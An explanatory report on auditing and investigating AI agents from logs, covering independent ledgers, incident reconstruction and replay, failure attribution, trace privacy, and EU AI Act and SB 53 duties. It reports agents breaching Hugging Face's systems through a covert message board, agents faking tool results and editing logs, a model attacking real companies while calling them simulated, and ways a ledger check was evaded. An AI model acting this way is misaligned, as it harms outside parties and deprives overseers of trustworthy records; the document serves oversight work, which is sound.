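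A grant is stronger evidence because a separate system records it before the action and ties it to particular arguments. If the agent attaches a different file, the hash no longer matches. A gateway could also look up the grant before delivering the email, which would have stopped the email in state C.

A person can approve several documents for the same recipient in one grant, which could reduce the number of prompts and the habit of approving them without reading. But a grant, like any logged approval, doesn't show whether the person understood what they approved.

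### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log alone can never support a claim like the one about March. Suppose the agent sent two emails with valid grants and logged both. In a second possible history, it also sent a third email without a grant and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

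The same argument yields three conditions for supporting a claim:

- **Coverage.** The independent records must rule out an unrecorded violation. Otherwise, one could add a hidden violation to the history without changing any of the evidence.
- **Authorization.** An independent record must show that a person approved each action with the arguments that matter. If only the agent records approvals, the evidence would look the same in a history where nobody approved anything.
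- **Completeness beyond integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's log are not enough, because they would all still verify if the agent had left an action out.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway that some emails avoid, for example, could still miss a violation.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If an independent record shows one relevant email and a complete grant log has no grant for it, the two records contradict the claim, regardless of what else happened that month.

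The proof assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the agent and its team may omit actions but never invent them. The second assumption is generous, since the altered harness in Hearsay did invent text. Without that assumption, claims would be no easier to support, but the evidence contradicting a claim could be weaker. In the email case, other people can use the account visible to the gateway, so only the agent's own log entry shows that the agent sent the email in state C. If that entry could be false, the auditor would need better evidence of who sent the email.

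Nobody has yet tested how well auditors can apply this method. Zhao and colleagues propose planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### What a second writer costs and misses

The computing overhead is small. In the Hearsay tests, the logging program delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The system was about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format. Someone has to update those rules when a harness changes its format.

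A second record also creates another copy of sensitive information. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that the software checking an action against a policy needs the action's parameters only briefly, while a ledger made for outside auditors keeps them permanently. Zhao and colleagues advise storing only the fields that the decision rule needs, but those fields are hard to identify in advance. The database-agent researchers deliberately left the model's arguments out of their records of refused calls, so for ten days of measurements they could see that a required field was missing but not where the model had put its value instead.

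A ledger of messages shows only that they were sent, not that they are true. Dai and colleagues tested this by having a harness change a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger. The ledger then recorded the false result as part of the harness's message to the model. The change took effect in 11 of 14 runs, and the ledger exposed all 11 because it also held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The check flagged none of 14 normal runs. A second writer therefore needs to record what programs did as well as what the harness told the model.

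The ledger cannot confirm the text of a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, one of the two missed alterations changed a failed test to a pass in such an output. The software also ignored user prompts, because no outside party had recorded what the user typed.

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps like these. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add a falsehood to each of 100 records without being detected, over two rounds. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 got past the original rule by repeating a genuine passage elsewhere in the record, because that rule checked only that a passage appeared in the ledger. A stricter rule, written after the first round, stopped most passages from counting twice. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged two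 of 21 clean records from one harness.

### Who can act as the second writer

A ledger protects against a faulty harness only if the harness can't change it, and the same is true of a dishonest operator. In the Hearsay tests, the database blocked the logging programs from editing or deleting entries, but its owner could have removed that restriction. An outside reviewer would therefore want a copy that the operator doesn't control.

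The model provider may have its own copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs in three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the other two harnesses, OpenAI returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A provider's copy also doesn't help when an AI company runs its own model in its own harness, because that company then controls all the records. METR faces this situation when it reviews Anthropic's internal agents.

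The services that an agent calls can also produce the record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service use its own key to sign a receipt for every call, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed token that authorises the agent, so the agent can't substitute another one. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge these receipts. Each receipt contains hashes of the input and output, so the owner still needs the original text to learn what the agent sent.

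Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator, that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them, and that services currently have no reason to adopt the system. A firm can set up its own mail gateway much sooner, though outsiders will find it less convincing.

### When an action can avoid the second writer

Even if a mail gateway records every file an agent emails, the agent might still upload a file to a website, and the gateway would have no entry for the upload. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. If someone bypasses it, the hash chain and the published roots remain valid even though the record is incomplete.

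Operators can reduce this risk by closing the other routes. In the main GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to an isolated network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Similarly, a company can give only the gateway the password for the mail server, so that the agent can't log in directly.

An outsider still has to trust that the operator left these restrictions in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which version of the software is running. An outsider could then compare that version with published code. They have not built this, and it would fail if someone stole the hardware's key or found a route outside the protected system.

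A claim should cover only what the records cover. A firm with complete logs from the gateway and the authorization server could support the claim that every email with an attachment that passed through the gateway in March had a grant. To extend that claim to every email with an attachment that the agent sent that month, the firm would also need evidence, such as the firewall settings in force throughout March, that the agent could not send email by any other route.

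## Reconstructing failures and incidents from traces

An investigator starts from damage that someone has already noticed, such as 214 missing accounts, and has to explain how it happened, whereas an auditor tests a claim about an agent's conduct. To explain the damage, the investigator chooses a time window, gathers the records, puts the events in order, finds the step that determined the outcome, and runs the agent again to test the explanation.

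Reconstructing an incident can take a lot of work. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server that OpenAI had not meant for communication, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

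### Choosing a window and gathering the records

The search window should begin well before the first visible damage. In the example of the deleted accounts, the run lasted two minutes, but an earlier run had written the misleading note on 3 October. A search limited to the morning of the deletion would not find the note's origin. OpenAI set METR's window at 26 June to 13 July, although agents had left their first message on an internal server on 12 May. According to OpenAI's investigation, training had also reinforced this kind of communication. METR could therefore explain what the agents did in July better than how they had learned to do it.

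METR worked mainly from transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the messages on the server. OpenAI chose most of the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To check whether this set was complete, METR randomly sampled messages from the server and looked in it for the agents that wrote them. It found the agents behind only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

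OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, found by a simple search for the message board's name. In the combined 1,300 transcripts, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and a probable author for another six. Since one sampled message remained unmatched, up to about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. Some transcripts also ended early or had gaps where an agent's environment had restarted, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

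This check was possible only because the server held a second record of the same messages. But OpenAI copied the server's contents on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the systems the server ran on. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out. Investigators should copy such records as soon as they suspect an incident.

### Putting events in order

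Timestamps from two machines are comparable only if their clocks agree. In the accounts example, the last backup appears to have finished 12 seconds before the deletion. But suppose the database server recorded the backup time and the harness recorded the deletion time. If the server's clock is 15 seconds behind the harness's, the backup finished three seconds after the deletion and may not contain the lost accounts.

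An investigator can estimate the difference between two machines' clocks from any exchange they both logged. Suppose the harness sent a request at 09:01:30 and received the reply at 09:01:32, while the server logged the request at 09:01:15.5 and its reply at 09:01:16.5. The midpoints are 09:01:31 and 09:01:16, so the server's clock is about 15 seconds slow. Since no message can arrive before it is sent, this estimate is wrong by at most half a second.

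METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so it had to estimate them. It looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, METR would place step 120 at 10:10. METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times on either side. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in the stretches between clusters.

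A timing error of 12 seconds matters little in an account of several days, but if two agents acted seconds apart, it makes it impossible to tell from the timestamps which acted first. Message content can help, since a reply must come after the message it answers.

### Testing the explanation by replay

With the events in order, the investigator looks for the step after which the outcome was set. Deleting the accounts made the loss final, but the agent may have been almost certain to delete them long before that. In a replay, engineers restore everything the model had received up to a chosen step, change one item if they wish, and let the agent continue. They have to repeat each test because the model's output varies. Here are some invented results for the deleted accounts, with the agent working on copies of the databases:

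| Restart point | Change | Runs that deleted production accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the note | None | 15 of 20 |
| Before the agent reads the note | Note removed | 1 of 20 |
| Before the agent reads the note | Note says that db-2 is production | 2 of 20 |
| After the search finds 214 accounts | None | 19 of 20 |

These results would show that the note caused most of the deletions, that a clearer note would have prevented most of them, and that the agent rarely reconsidered once it had a list of accounts. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a count of 15 from a count of 1, because the 95% intervals for the true rates are about 51–91% and 0–25%, but not enough to distinguish 1 from 2.

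Replay led Anthropic to change its account of a real incident. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that its models had attacked real companies because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that the targets were part of a simulated exercise. In September, Anthropic reran the models from points within the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real led Claude Mythos 5 to acknowledge more often that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and regrets relying on the model's stated beliefs.

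In the original run, another model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, and Anthropic had cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. In most reruns, the model continued the attack. A transcript records only one of the many ways a run could have gone, so good behaviour in one transcript may be luck.

Replay is most exact for the model's next decision, because a full log can supply the same input. After that, the agent may take a new step that the log has no result for, so engineers have to run the tool or make up a result. Running the tool may give a different answer than it would have at the time, because a broken test database has been fixed or a web page has changed. Engineers can't repeat an attack on a real company, so they have to simulate it, and the agent may notice that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version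 of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

The provider may also have retired or updated the original model, or restricted access to it, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the July activity. Restricting access was a sensible way to contain the model, but it limits who can rerun the agents. Even a good replay shows only how likely a result was from a given point, not what caused it in the original run.

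### Automatic failure attribution

Replaying every step of a long run is expensive, so researchers are trying to get software to find the likely cause from the log alone. They call this failure attribution. The program has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest wrong action that contributed to the failure:

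*t*(err) = min { *t* : action *t* was wrong and contributed to the failure }

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes how researchers score the answers. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the program names the agent in the benchmark's label, and step accuracy is the same measure for the step. A more lenient score also accepts answers within a few steps of the label.

Much of this research uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. In early tests, language models were hardly better than chance at identifying the step responsible for the failure.

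Results from October 2026 are better but still weak. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a language model that screens the logs directly:

| Part of Who&When | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system (58 logs) | 53% | 19% |
| Generated teams (126 logs) | 42% | 29% |

The paper's full method, which models how an error spreads from one step to later ones, had the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark. But every method compared had much lower step accuracy than agent accuracy.

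Some of this gap exists because runs have more steps than agents. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 2% chance of naming the right step. In longer runs, more steps also separate a mistake from its visible effect.

A more basic difficulty is that a failure can have several defensible causes. One expert might blame the deleted accounts on the decision to search db-2 without checking what it was, and another on the deletion without approval. A third might blame the note, which came from a different run that isn't in this log. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark two of these experts wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the assumption of a single correct answer, rather than a lack of ability, explains the models' poor scores. It recommends collecting several diagnoses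 from different models.

Who&When is also small. On the 58 hand-built logs, a step accuracy of 19% means 11 correct answers, which is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 31%. A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the doubt about labels by using deliberately created failures. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which they know which error caused the failure. However, a single planted error may be easier to find than a natural failure that develops from several small ones.

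*BLADE* (2026) also withholds the correct answer to the agents' task in its tests, which is more realistic because an investigator often doesn't have it either. For now, these programs are best used to suggest a few candidate steps that engineers can test by replay.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

Dates from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's own disclosure show how long the warning signs had been available:

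| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and instances of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the internal server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
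| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents gain access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion that it had detected earlier that week |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

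Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, within about five days of its start. OpenAI was alerted to activity in its own systems eight days after the start. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security data, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and produce a timeline in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the log because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face's records showed what the attacker had done, but not which model was responsible or who was running it.

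OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but its reasoning monitors mainly covered internal coding agents, not research tests like this one. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after learning what to look for, so the monitor might be less effective against a new kind of incident.

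Better monitoring alone might not have been enough. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in the test were using a server as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant it was. OpenAI did not shut the test down until 22 days later. A single escalation record covering the observations of May, June and early July would have made the pattern easier to see. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

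The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. These shared details linked the two companies' records, much as a trace identifier links records from different programs within one company.

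### Tampering and errors in the analysis

Some agents tried to falsify the evidence. METR estimates that agents faked tool results in over 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious experiments. Agents also edited log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded by a different mechanism. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's estimate and OpenAI's statement can both be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts.

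The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that METR did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

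The result also depended on what METR searched for. Its first search for deception missed the faked tool results, which METR discovered in follow-up work. A later search for tampering led it to at least 96 cases. The Hearsay tests showed that models can also overlook changes to a single short record, so people should check any important finding against the original entries.

### Anthropic's incidents and the value of outside logs

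Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed in July on the 24th of that month, one day into a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure. No outside party had alerted it. Anthropic told the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. It had kept the evidence all along, but acknowledges that live monitoring or a more thorough review of its logs could have exposed the problem sooner.

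| Incident | First detected by | Event to detection | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face | 2 to 5 days | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three, earliest in April | Anthropic | About 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic | About 7 months | 7 to 8 months |

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which its first search had missed, on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

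In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic does not indicate that the removal was how it learned of the package. It later contacted PyPI's team itself.

Outside logs are therefore a useful but unreliable way to detect attacks. Hugging Face had software that searched its security data for intrusions, while the organisations in Anthropic's cases either did not collect such data or did not recognise what was in it. An outside party that notices an attack also needs a way to identify the agents' operator. Otherwise it can close the breach, but the agents may continue elsewhere.

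Outside systems can also catch what a monitor misses. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on its incident transcripts, those that read the reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. PyPI's defences, which had no access to that reasoning, removed the package. Developers can get some of the same benefit from their own network logs. In a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to a public address should raise an alert, regardless of the agent's reasoning about it.

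## Privacy, retention and legal duties

Anthropic was able to find a January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts for seven months. Keeping transcripts that long also preserves private text unrelated to any incident, so a company has to decide what to remove, who may read the rest and when to delete it. European law limits these decisions by requiring some logs and restricting the storage of personal data.

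### What a trace reveals about people

A file server's log might show that an employee opened a salary list, but an agent's trace can contain the list itself, because the harness sends the text to the model. If the agent prints its settings while debugging, the trace may also contain passwords.

Many of the people whose data appears in a trace never used the agent. For example, an agent that sorts a manager's inbox copies messages from colleagues, customers and job applicants into its log. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found a group of tool calls in which its customers' agents retrieved patients' medical records.

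Copying data into traces also weakens access rules. If an agent reads a salary list that only three people can open, every engineer who debugs the agent can read it in the trace. Because the harness resends earlier text at each step, a file that the agent reads at step 5 of a 200-step run can appear in 195 later inputs. To delete the file from the log, software has to find every copy.

An employee's user interaction trace is a detailed record of their work, including when they started, what they asked for, which suggestions they refused and how long they took to answer each prompt. Safety staff need some of this data to detect when employees approve actions out of habit, but a manager could also use it to rank employees.

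### Redaction and separate storage

The strongest protection is to remove sensitive text before storing the record, which is called redaction at capture. Simple pattern matching can find card numbers and access keys, which have a fixed format. Names and medical details usually require a language model, which will miss some and remove some harmless text. A tool that catches 99% of passwords would still miss 100 a day if the agents handled 10,000 a day.

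Redaction can also remove the evidence an investigator needs. In the example of the deleted accounts, an engineer who saw only blanked-out email addresses could not tell why a customer at contest@example.com was among the test accounts, and could not replay the run exactly.

Replacing each sensitive value with a consistent code preserves more evidence than deleting it. If two logs both contain the code c81f for a customer, an investigator can match the records without learning the customer's name. An ordinary hash is a poor code for short values because someone could hash every possible value and look for a match. There are only a billion nine-digit customer numbers, for example. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, which the company stores separately from the logs. The coded records are still personal data for a company that can reverse the codes.

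Storing message content separately lets a team limit most engineers to metadata, such as times, tool names and identifiers, but metadata can also reveal sensitive information. For example, weekly calls to a cancer clinic's booking service suggest that a user has cancer, even if the log contains no messages.

The separation also solves a problem with tamper-evident logs. Deleting a passage from an ordinary hash chain makes the chain fail its check. A company can instead put only a hash of the text in the chain:

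c = H(r, text)

Here r is a long random number stored with the text. After the company deletes both, an auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that a record existed, but can no longer learn what it contained. Without r, nobody can test guesses about the missing text against c.

### Access by case

With case-based access, a reviewer must give the number of an open case to read a run's text. The system then grants access to the runs in that case for a limited time and records who read what. In the case of the deleted accounts, the reviewer could read the run that deleted them and the earlier run that wrote the misleading note, but could not browse the engineer's other work.

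The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, sets similar safeguards for developers who use especially sensitive personal data, such as health data, to correct bias. They must limit the data's reuse, document access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions are a reasonable model for safety review, though they don't govern it.

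Limiting reviewers to the runs in their case slows an investigation whenever a new clue leads to a run outside it. An emergency procedure can let a reviewer open that run immediately and justify it afterwards. Random checks for missed misconduct are harder to handle because reviewers have to read runs that nobody suspects. A company can open a standing case for these checks, with a fixed number of runs and names replaced by codes, but reviewers will still see some innocent people's work.

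The access log protects people only if someone independent of the reviewers checks it. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, advises companies to define in advance who can access logs and when.

### Aggregate analysis with Clio

Some questions don't require a person to read any individual run. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, uses language models to find patterns in conversations. It works in four steps:

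1. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private information.
4. Software arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Clio also drops groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private details. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

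Anthropic's autonomy study used the company's privacy-preserving tools to analyse 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude judged that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. A company can use such a figure to decide where it needs closer supervision.

The study also shows how privacy protections limit analysis. One group consisted of agents building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary development work. Anthropic believes that many apparent thefts of this kind were security tests, but its privacy rules prevented analysts from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The study also excluded groups with too few tool calls or customers, so if only one customer's agent had repeatedly deleted production data, the results could have omitted it. Aggregate analysis can therefore measure common behaviour, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare incident and can't reconstruct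 one.

### A retention schedule and its consequences

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day. Each run produces 2 MB of text, with repeated passages stored once, and 20 KB of metadata. The company might keep different records for different periods:

| Records | Runs a day | Kept for | Storage | What becomes impossible after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every run | 100,000 | 30 days | 6 TB | Reading or replaying most ordinary runs |
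| Full text of runs that deleted data, made payments or changed production systems | 2,000 | 1 year | 1.5 TB | Explaining harm from these actions that someone reports late |
| Full text of a random sample | 1,000 | 1 year | 0.7 TB | Estimating how common an old fault was |
| Full text and case records of flagged runs | 100 | 3 years | 0.2 TB | Comparing a new case with the evidence from an old one |
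| Metadata of every run | 100,000 | 2 years | 1.5 TB | Establishing whether an agent acted at all |

The whole schedule needs about 10 TB, while keeping the full text of every run for a year would need 73 TB. The gain in privacy is larger, because the company would hold the text of about 1.1 million runs more than 30 days old instead of 33.5 million.

The random sample would still let analysts study common faults. If agents misreport their success in 2% of runs, a sample covering three months would contain about 1,800 examples. But if a customer complains about a particular run three months later, the chance that the sample includes it is only 1%.

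The schedule would also limit the investigation of the deleted accounts. If the deletion happened in mid-November, the company would already have discarded most text from 3 October, when an earlier run wrote the misleading note. The metadata could show which run wrote the note but not why. To avoid this, the company could keep the text of any run whose notes are still in use.

An incident like Anthropic's from January would be even harder to investigate. If no monitor had flagged the run and it had made none of the listed changes, its text would probably have been deleted long before August. Metadata that included network addresses could show the connection to an outside system, but not what the agent believed it was doing.

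The software should log what it deletes, when and under which rule, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a scheduled deletion for tampering. Staff also need a way to suspend deletion for an open case or a legal order. Backups and exported copies must follow the same schedule, or they will still contain the deleted text. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

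### Logging and retention under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that fixes software bugs.

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's official online edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisations using the system monitor its operation.

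The EU AI Act's record-keeping requirements are quite general for most systems, though VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, calls them strict. As appliedAI Institute points out, the text doesn't specify which data to log. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It also doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim about an agent.

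The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, especially data protection law.

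Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, not a recommended period for every prompt and file. It is unclear under the Act whether a company could meet the duty by keeping metadata for two years and most text for 30 days, as in the example. That probably depends on whether the metadata is enough to identify risks in that system. For an agent that rejects job applicants, reviewers would probably also need the reasons for each decision and the information behind it.

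The words "under their control" matter when a provider hosts the agent. A customer that exports traces to its own store gains control of a copy, and probably a duty to keep it. In the report of the Singapore meeting on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. A contract should therefore state who keeps which logs and how the other parties can obtain them.

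Technical documentation has a much longer retention period, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* gives as ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An investigator may therefore be able to learn how a system was designed long after the company has deleted the records of what it did.

The amended AI Act states that EU privacy law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A company therefore can't cite Article 12 of the AI Act to justify storing every employee's prompts indefinitely. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

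### When the European duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Duty | Annex III uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Retention by providers (Article 19) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
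| Retention and monitoring by deployers (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

It is unclear whether the reporting duty in the last row, Article 73, applies to anyone before December 2027. The regulation didn't change the article's starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives as August 2026. But the duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

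A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for agents, whose models and tools change often, but the regulation doesn't specify which of these changes count as significant.

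### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

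- 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The company may send an incomplete report and complete it later. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI suggests that a report sent within two days will often contain little about causes. An escalation record can at least show when the company became aware of the incident and what it knew then.

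After reporting, the provider must investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, the provider would be prudent to save the model version, instructions, tool definitions and stored notes, and to run any experiments on a copy.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance would apply this rule when a provider has not answered within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reports should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable. The AI Act required final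 guidance by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

The European Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will receive reports on many high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain all the data it considers necessary to assess compliance, so these companies must be able to stop their deletion software.

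### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the models are used for. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

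The statute defines four kinds of incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

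If an agent broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the incident might fall under the clause on deception, but it would not meet the definition of loss of control. Traces would be the main evidence of how the agent had evaded monitoring.

SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping agent logs. Its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and Article 73's deadlines similarly depend on when the provider becomes aware of it. These deadlines therefore don't make developers discover incidents sooner. Discovery may take months, and a developer that keeps few logs may never discover an incident.

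### Standards in progress

Two standards could make the logging duty more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, had reached the Draft International Standard stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, by 2025. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In a paper based on guidance current in September 2026, Zhao and colleagues described standards bodies as still drafting guidance on logging.

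Companies can use the drafts for planning, but following a draft doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. A European standard creates that presumption only after the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. An ISO standard doesn't create it just by being finished.

### How much to keep

The best argument for keeping more data is that companies often learn what to look for only after an incident. A company in Anthropic's position that deleted its logs after the Act's six-month minimum would have lost the evidence from January before it started looking.

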